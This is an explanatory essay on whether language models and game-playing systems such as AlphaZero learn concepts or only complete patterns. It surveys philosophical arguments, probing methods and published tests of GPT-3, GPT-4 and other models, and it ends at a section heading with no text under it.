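# Do language models and game-playing AI understand concepts, or only complete patterns?

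## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Language models are computer programs that produce text. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI unveiled in 2020, was the first to become widely known, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of the same kind. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, choose moves in chess, Go and similar games. Both use neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. A network turns an input (some text, a board position) into an output (a next word, a move). A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by changing them bit by bit until the outputs score well.

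The disagreement about what such a system has learned is mostly about concepts. A concept is a representation that groups varied instances of one thing or property and that a system can use to recognise, infer and act. A chess player who has the concept of check can spot a check in a position nobody has played before, infer that the king has to escape, and move accordingly. A system that only completes patterns might get most of the same positions right because they resemble positions from its training, but fail on an unusual one.

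One popular view is that language models merely autocomplete, while game players acquire real concepts because they learn from the consequences of their own moves. Others reject one or both halves of this view. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the much better models of later years do not answer it unless we also know how they get their results.

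### Two ways of learning

Language models start with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that in fact comes next. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

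In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the average loss over a stretch of text, and repeats this across a collection that can contain trillions of words. To write something new, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

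Texts differ in what a model must learn to predict them. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that gets better at predicting sentences like these has learned, in some form, something about arithmetic and Virginia Woolf.

Game players learn by reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards the results of the actions a system takes. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject describes a loop. At each step the system (the "agent") observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state, and the loop starts again. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of the total reward still to come:

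total reward from step t = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

where T is the last step. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Suppose one move captures a queen but leads to a win half the time, a draw 20% of the time and a loss 30% of the time. Its expected total is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A quiet move that wins 60%, draws 30% and loses 10% is worth 0.5, and the agent should prefer it, queen or no queen. In self-play, the form of reinforcement learning that AlphaZero uses, the opponent is a copy of the system itself.

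The two kinds of system differ less sharply than the popular view assumes. Companies train their language models further after next-token prediction. In the last of the three training stages that Jurafsky and Martin describe, reinforcement learning or a similar method trains the model to produce replies that people prefer. A chatbot of 2026 has therefore learned in both ways. But at least in the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns from what other people wrote, whereas a game player's own moves determine which positions it sees next.

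### What the objective leaves open

A loss and a reward both measure results, and this similarity matters more for this debate than the difference between them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward a chess program for winning and never for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because the reward should specify what to achieve and leave open how. Similarly, a language model can achieve a low loss with any internal arrangement that gives high probabilities to the right tokens, whether it contains concepts or a vast stock of memorised phrases.

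In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine now nicknamed Blockhead. Programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense, and the machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine would respond sensibly in any such conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible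 situations while only one of them is intelligent.

Block anticipated the objection that such a machine could not exist. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the list would hold 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That defends the philosophical point but makes the machine a poor model of anything real. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, also disputes the philosophical point. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

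The Blockhead argument also applies to games. A table listing the best move for every chess position would earn the maximum reward with no concept of check, material or attack. So a system that learns by acting is no more guaranteed to have concepts than one that learns by predicting.

Real networks are far too small to be such tables. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. The sceptic can more plausibly argue that the model blends memorised examples, which Millière and Buckner call interpolation, and so does well on anything close to them. The model would need no concepts to do this, and its failures would occur on inputs far from the examples.

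On the other side, Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026) disputes the inference from "trained to predict" to "only predicts". Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain organises itself by predicting its next sensory input, but the person doing the sum is not aware of predicting anything. Alexander holds that prediction likewise shaped the machinery inside a language model, and that what the machinery does has to be described separately. His example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is to predict one token, but the researchers found that Claude tracks the relevant quantities as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space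 and rotates those curves to compare them, which is different from looking up which token tends to follow which.

Millière and Buckner call this error the "redescription fallacy". They say it comes from ignoring the later training stages and treating a system's training goal as a complete account of what the system does.

The argument removes a bad objection, but it does not show that any given model has concepts. Selection for reproduction produced bacteria as well as mathematicians. Similarly, training can reward a rich mechanism wherever it predicts better, but it can also produce a simpler one that predicts well enough.

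### Who has to prove what

Sceptics reply that the burden of proof now falls on whoever claims the richer mechanism, and past results support them. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a model reads a short argument and decides which of two statements fits it. In one example, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the full rights of a citizen. The model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". An early language model called BERT came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the data to remove those clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. It had learned a heuristic, a shortcut rule that works in common cases without capturing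 the underlying principle. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models may find such clues in any test people devise, including clues too subtle for people to see.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports the same suspicion with an argument from parsimony. It argues that if nobody can inspect a model, and pattern matching suffices to explain its answers to everyday questions about cause and effect, better scores alone don't justify crediting newer models with more abstract representations. It adds that people also rely on pattern matching for such questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues for the opposite default. It says we credit other people and animals with minds because that best explains what they do, so we should do the same for a system that answers questions and works through problems unless someone gives a specific reason not to.

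Neither default matters much once better evidence is available. The parsimony argument depends on nobody being able to look inside the system, but researchers can look inside many networks. Pattern matching also may not always be the simpler hypothesis. If a system answers correctly in far more situations than it could have stored, a compact rule may be a simpler explanation.

The kind of evidence that would help depends on the position one is arguing with. Some sceptics think that text alone can never be enough because it lacks grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it stands for through perception, action or some other link to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made that case in 2020 with a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus. Others allow models a lesser sort of knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Yildirim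 and Paul's notion of "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded conceptual understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz think that discoveries about the insides of models have made it hard to defend the view that they merely imitate, and distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model might have. Masley goes further in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), but does not claim that the models have conscious experience, which is a separate question. *Beyond World Models* (2025) takes a more demanding view. It argues that even a world model, an internal representation of an environment's state and rules that a system uses to predict or plan, would fall short of human understanding, much as checking every step of a proof falls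 short of understanding it. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that these systems have a new and nonhuman form of understanding, and give AlphaZero as one example. Millière and Buckner think that much of the disagreement comes from unstated differences over what words like "meaning" and "representation" require, which determine in advance what evidence each side will count. They recommend combining careful experiments on behaviour with study of the mechanism.

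### Four tests

Questions about concepts become easier to test when one splits them up:

1. Can the concept be read from the system's activations?
2. Does the system use it?
3. Does it hold up in unfamiliar situations?
4. Can the system acquire a new concept from evidence?

Activations are the numbers a network computes inside itself while processing an input. Researchers look for a concept in them by training a probe, a small model that uses the activations to predict a property such as "the king is in check". Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", although the nearest noun is singular, so a competent model should keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they have already labelled, train a probe on the activations from one layer, and then test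 it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the grammar case, they would remove the information about number and leave the rest alone. If the model used that information, verbs should stop agreeing with their subjects, and Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which agreement did get worse. The model's errors allow a more precise test. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" in the activations. If changing the activations so that the probe reads "singular" also corrects the verb, there is good reason to say that the model had represented the subject wrongly. This matters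 because a representation, unlike a mere cause, has to be capable of being wrong. However, Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, warns that amplifying an activation beyond its normal range reveals less about how the system ordinarily recognises things.

A system may have and use a representation that works only for familiar cases. The third test therefore moves the system away from its training, where interpolation should fail but a grasp of the principle should not. This is hard to do with full-sized language models, because they have trained on so much text that nobody can be sure what is new to them. Small models trained on controlled data make it easier. Millière and Buckner describe models that trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs, yet still got agreement right when many words came between them. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability,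 from performance on a particular occasion, and people fail this sort of test too. For example, they find a certain logic puzzle much easier when it is about catching under-age drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. If a system fails whenever the surface details change, that is strong evidence that it lacks the concept, but a single failure proves little.

Passing all three of these tests does not show whether a system can form a concept it does not yet have. Wu gives the example of two systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can identify which places connect and which route is shortest, including routes the mapmaker never considered, so no question about the map can distinguish them. Both then receive reports about a different environment, which state whether each of the fifteen possible connections exists. One system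 uses the reports to make a new map. The other cannot make a map from the same complete information and keeps using the old one. Asking more or harder questions about a familiar domain therefore cannot show whether a system could master an unfamiliar one.

How a system is introduced to a new concept also matters. In another of Wu's examples, devices have four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge), each present or absent, and a rule such as "trigger or gate, and charge" decides which devices belong to a category. A system may apply any such rule perfectly once someone states it but fail to find the rule from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits them. Another system may find the rule from examples chosen for it but waste its turns when it has to choose which devices to examine. A system may also learn a rule and lose it when its memory resets.

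Wu adds that one has to specify which system has the ability. If a network builds up a concept over millions of training games, that is evidence about the training process. The finished network, whose weights no longer change, may be unable to form a new one. If a language model works out a new rule with the help of a program that searches for and checks candidate answers, the ability belongs to the model and the program together, and it takes a further experiment to find out how much the model contributes.

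## GPT-3: few-shot learning and the first tests of understanding

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was the first system on which large numbers of people tried out these questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the text, and the rest came from a more selective set of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. The 2020 version was trained only to predict the next token, without the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot, so it is a cleaner test of what a model can learn from prediction than any chatbot of 2026.

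### Learning from a prompt

Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually retrained it on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its weights. In few-shot prompting they instead write some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text they give the model (the prompt) and leave the last one unfinished. One of the tasks that Brown and colleagues set was to restore words whose letters they had rotated. A short prompt for it might read:

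lyinevitab = inevitably

ctsobje = objects

ionsuccess =

Anyone who has spotted the rule will see that the next word should be "succession". The model's weights don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations while it processes the prompt. GPT-3 restored 4% of these scrambled words when the prompt contained only an instruction, 22% with one example and about 38% with a hundred.

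Brown and colleagues thought the model was learning this task on the spot, because text like this is unlikely to occur in the training data. They were less sure about few-shot prompting in general. When GPT-3 translates French after a few examples, it must have learned to translate during training, and the examples only help it recognise the task. Other tasks could fall anywhere between these two cases.

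### Sums and invented words

Arithmetic gave clearer results because the researchers could generate as many new problems as they liked. They tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt, and counted only answers that were exactly right.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
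| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

The next-largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of the others.

GPT-3 might have memorized the answers. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test, written in two common ways. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, a mistake one would expect from a faulty calculation but not from recalling a stored answer. The search covered only three-digit problems and would have missed any written in other ways. There are only 10,000 possible two-digit additions, compared with a million three-digit ones, so the perfect score on two-digit addition in the first row is weaker evidence against memorization than the 80% on three-digit addition in the second.

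The lower half of the table can be read in two opposite ways. Brown and colleagues took it as a sign of some capacity to generalise to longer numbers. A system with no method would get almost no four-digit sums right, since a blind guess succeeds less than once in several thousand tries. A sceptic would point instead to the fall from 80% on three-digit addition to 25% on four-digit addition. A person who can add works column by column, a procedure that applies to numbers of any length, and longer numbers only bring more chances to slip. If GPT-3 had such a procedure and slipped at a constant rate, its 80.2% on three-digit addition would mean it got about 93% of columns right, and it would score about 75% on four digits and 69% on five. Its actual scores were far lower.

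So GPT-3 did not add the way a slightly careless schoolchild does, but it may still have had part of a method, or a method that the format obstructed. A language model receives a long number in chunks that may not line up with the place-value columns. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had early access to the model, reports in *GPT 3*, a long web page of experiments, that arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers contained commas, which make the chunks regular. GPT-3 also had to answer without showing any working. Gwern describes a simple maths problem that it failed in a single step but solved when the prompt recast it as a dialogue. Test scores alone cannot separate these explanations. Doing so requires tracing the mechanism, as Anthropic's researchers later did for addition in one of their own models.

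In another task, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word and had it write a sentence using the word. The prompt began with one example written by a person, about a small furry animal called a "whatpu". Given the definition of a "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who had received one from an uncle and loved to play it at home. The definition did not mention playing, so the model was drawing on what it had learned about instruments. It did less well with "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something. In its sentence, the characters "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out and ate ice cream.

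GPT-3 wrote only five such sentences, though the researchers produced them in one sitting and left none out. The task is also easier than it looks, because the definition places the new word in a familiar category, and "guitar" would fit the same sentence. GPT-3 had to attach a new label to a concept it may already have had, which is much less demanding than forming a new concept from evidence.

### Tests of common sense

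Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 struggled with what they called "common sense physics", for example whether cheese will melt in a fridge. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (August 2020), Marcus and Davis looked for more failures of this sort. Gary Marcus, then at the company Robust AI, was already a prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI refused them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their prompts.

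Most of the prompts were the beginnings of little stories, which GPT-3 had to continue. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them at two temperature settings. At 0, GPT-3 always picks the most likely next token, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less likely one. Marcus and Davis then judged each continuation a success, a failure or "flawed".

In one story that GPT-3 had to continue, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of something else. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, you are very thirsty, and you drink it. When the added ingredient was bleach, GPT-3 at temperature 0 wrote that you ended up in hospital, which counted as a success. When it was grape juice, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." The two answers together are more informative than either alone, because grape juice is harmless and should have led to a harmless ending.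 GPT-3 was probably following the story's pattern, in which a character who can't smell the drink is about to come to harm.

In another, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had you cut the door in half with a table saw, which is built into a workbench and can't cut a standing door. At 0.7, it had you take the table apart, which is a good answer. Some verdicts are debatable. In one example, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup, and GPT-3 has the customer ask to share a neighbour's. Marcus and Davis mark this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

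Of the 157 runs, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Their article in MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported problems in every kind of reasoning they had tried, including biological, physical and social. Its full title adds that OpenAI's language generator "has no idea what it's talking about".

Critics complained that Marcus and Davis had selected failures. The two published every run of their final questions, successes included, but they had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. They disclosed this and called their totals "essentially meaningless". Gwern objects that the game's developers had retrained the model on adventure stories and altered its settings, and points out that GPT-3 itself solved about half of the questions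 that AI Dungeon had failed. The 45% success rate therefore measures GPT-3's performance only on questions that a related model had already got wrong, and can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use. The individual failures still show that GPT-3 did not reliably apply everyday knowledge about juice or doors.

### Can a bad prompt hide an ability?

A month before the article appeared, Gwern (2020) had reminded GPT-3's users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." GPT-3 was trained to continue a text as the writer would, whether or not the writer was right. If an opening looks like a joke or the work of a careless author, a silly continuation may be the best prediction. The grape juice story is open to this objection because writers who mention that a character can't smell a drink usually have a reason, so a human reader might expect poison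 too.

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way around the problem. Its writer gave GPT-3 a prompt that introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers correctly even when the questions are silly, then asked him some commonsense questions that Marcus had used earlier. GPT-3 answered all of them well, including how many cookies there are if two plates hold one each.

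Better prompts also raised scores on established tests. In one benchmark, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 did little better than chance, but according to Gwern, better prompts raised its score above 70%. Sampling settings can also give misleading results. One commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, another forum discussion, pointed out that if the most likely answer is wrong, temperature 0 will produce it every time, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

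Results like these prove that the model contains the relevant information, provided that the prompt doesn't give the answer away and the model answers correctly much more often than it would by chance. In that case, the earlier failures were failures of performance, not competence.

But the maxim cannot excuse every failure by GPT-3, because if one can always blame the prompt, no result could ever count against the model. A right answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge when a person keeps trying until something works. Ten coin tosses will give the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least once 99.9% of the time, and a person who stops at the right answer has supplied the knowledge themselves. A fair test fixes the prompt first and then uses questions that nobody tried while designing the prompt.

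There can also be evidence that GPT-3 lacks an ability. Gwern tested it on parity, the problem of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers, not only at the answers it gave. These probabilities stayed almost exactly equal however many examples the prompt contained. Nothing suggests that an unlucky choice of token was hiding an ability, although a quite different prompt might conceivably have done better.

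Davis (2022) also questioned whether prompts that seem to reveal understanding actually do. A LessWrong user had found that GPT-3 could often distinguish nonsense questions from real ones if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing unusual questions from ordinary ones, and so would also answer "yo be real" to a sensible question on an odd subject. If so, the prompt had brought out a heuristic that happened to work on the first examples people thought of.

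### The stochastic parrot

The phrase most people now associate with this side of the argument, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about the harms of ever-larger models, such as the prejudices they absorb from web text. "Stochastic" means randomly determined, like a language model's choice of tokens. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how they tend to combine but "without any reference to meaning".

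The first of two arguments for the definition is about readers. In conversation, people constantly model each other's beliefs and intentions. Bender and colleagues think we do the same with any fluent text, and so find a coherence in it that we have put there ourselves. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and GPT-3 had already given reason to take this argument seriously. In a test by Brown and colleagues, people could tell whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or a human 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

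The other argument, which also underlies Bender and Koller's octopus, is that the model has no access to meaning because languages pair forms with meanings and the training data contains only forms. Bender and colleagues conclude that the model's text is not, and could not be, based on a model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a good reason to deny that the model intends to communicate, but it is a weaker reason to deny that it has a model of the world, since training on forms could produce one if it improved the predictions. Researchers can investigate whether this happened by looking at activations or, as others did with GPT-3, by testing whether the model can map words for colours and directions onto the things they describe.

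GPT-3's arithmetic also fits the definition badly. Hardly any of the three-digit sums appeared in the training data, so the model wasn't joining together copies of them. One can stretch "information about how forms combine" to cover whatever the network did instead, but the phrase would then also cover a correct method of addition and no longer rule anything out.

In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, clarified that "stochastic parrot" described language models and not AI in general. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, who has also written about understanding in AI.) The original definition covers only language models, so it implies nothing about AlphaZero. People who call all AI a stochastic parrot need a separate argument.

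### The same questions two years later

OpenAI kept updating GPT-3, and by 2022 people were trying old questions on newer versions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes one about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. An earlier GPT-3 had made up explanations, including that the tweets brought business to North Korea. The newer version replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI had patched failures after people published them.

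A few months later Scott Alexander took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and ran them on the current version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can show improvement but never deterioration. They reran the whole collection, 80 prompts at a single setting, and counted 40 successes (50%, against 45% in 2020), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. GPT-3 now answered that the dining table should be turned sideways to get it through the doorway. But when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it answered five, though it had correctly answered seven in 2020.

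Davis and Marcus called this a slight improvement on a strict scale, though they found the new answers much less bizarre and the errors subtler. With so few prompts, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. The strict scale may also have hidden some progress, because the new model often added advice after finishing the story, and one bad suggestion could make the whole answer a failure. They failed one answer to a story about soup because it suggested asking for a fork, though they described the rest as fine. Selection remained a problem in the critics' work too. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) says the results are somewhat cherry-picked for failure and that he left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 had got right.

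These scores come from a model that is now more than four years old, and they don't show what the much stronger models of 2026 can do. If one of those models succeeded on the same prompts, the result would be hard to interpret, because the answers may have been in its training data. Marcus and Davis put their prompts on the web in 2020, along with comments explaining the answers, and any model trained on later web text may have been trained on them. For the dining table, they wrote that the natural solutions are to tip it on its side or take off its legs.

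A model that has already seen a test question doesn't always do much better on it. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training data included 132 questions from the Winograd schemas, a well-known test of commonsense reasoning, partly because of a bug in the program that should have removed such overlaps. When they left out every question their search had flagged, the score fell by only 2.6%. So a later success on a public question could come from memory, from training aimed at that type of failure, or from a better grasp of tables and doorways, and we can't tell which from the success alone.

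New variants of the questions can help distinguish understanding from memorisation. One could replace the grape juice with apple juice in one version and drain cleaner in another, or make the table too wide to fit through the doorway at any angle. A model that had only memorised the published answer would still recommend tipping the table on its side.

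## Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it

Definitions are among the easiest answers to memorise, because textbooks and websites repeat them in much the same words. Teachers still treat a good definition as a sign that a student understands, and they are usually right. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked why this inference works for people and whether it works for language models.

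Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to catch the error. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues consider all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation, f, labels each text valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of texts that a person can label correctly throughout only if their interpretation is f*. A model has potemkin understanding if

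f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f*

The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, they can pass an exam written for people and still not understand the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues' main example is the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no. They argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

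### Thirty-two concepts, seven models

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the full rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

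The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
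- **Generation:** produce an example that meets certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players in which particular players have a strategy that is best whatever the others do.
- **Editing:** change or complete a text so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one. One such task was to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

After defining a concept correctly, models failed to apply it at published rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that random guessing would score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

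In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its output was an example. These seven models and two others contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The published "incoherence" score is 0.22 because it is also doubled. The table shows the rates without the doubling.

| Model | Misclassified | Failed to generate | Failed to edit | Contradicted itself |
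|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that doubling the failure rates makes them look bigger. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for generation and editing, which were never doubled, so the models did fail about 40% of those tasks.

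Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken. The table supports this for GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself and still failed about half of the editing tasks. Those failures must have another cause, perhaps a stable misunderstanding. Some may also have been defensible disagreements with the graders, since whether a Reddit comment shows a particular bias is partly a matter of judgement.

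A definition alone may be too weak a keystone, and a fairer test might also require some correct uses. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated such a test by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, then checking whether the model got ten more right. The longer keystone helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it in only about 60% of attempts.

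Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that works without human graders. After a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. That assumes every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but some could come from a badly worded question or a slip in counting generations.

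### Probable and improbable answers

Other research suggests why a model might define a concept better than it applies it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing lists of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

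*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the formal argument for this prediction is Bayesian. Suppose a model has to recover a sentence s from a coded message m. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | m) is proportional to P(m | s) × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of the sentence as ordinary text, and P(m | s) is the probability that encoding s would give m. A cipher is deterministic, so P(m | s) is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for all others, and P(s) makes no difference. But if the network applies the cipher only approximately, P(m | s) is slightly above 0 for some wrong sentences, and a common one can come out as more probable than the right one. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

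GPT-4 made a mistake decoding a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 12 places. It decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone who understood the instructions would find the two calculations about equally hard.

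A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more intermediate steps when the answer was improbable. Unusual tasks gave it much less trouble than they had given earlier models. For example, it was almost perfect at making acronyms from the second letters of words, though it needed far more steps for this than for ordinary acronyms.

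Text probability could explain part of the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found. A definition of ABAB rhyme is very probable text, while the right word to fill a blank in an unfamiliar poem may not be. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss both findings and conclude that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". They point out that probability also influences people, who can miss a typo in a predictable sentence, but they think GPT-4's gap on the cipher is too large to be consistent with a robust understanding of the task.

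### People make similar errors

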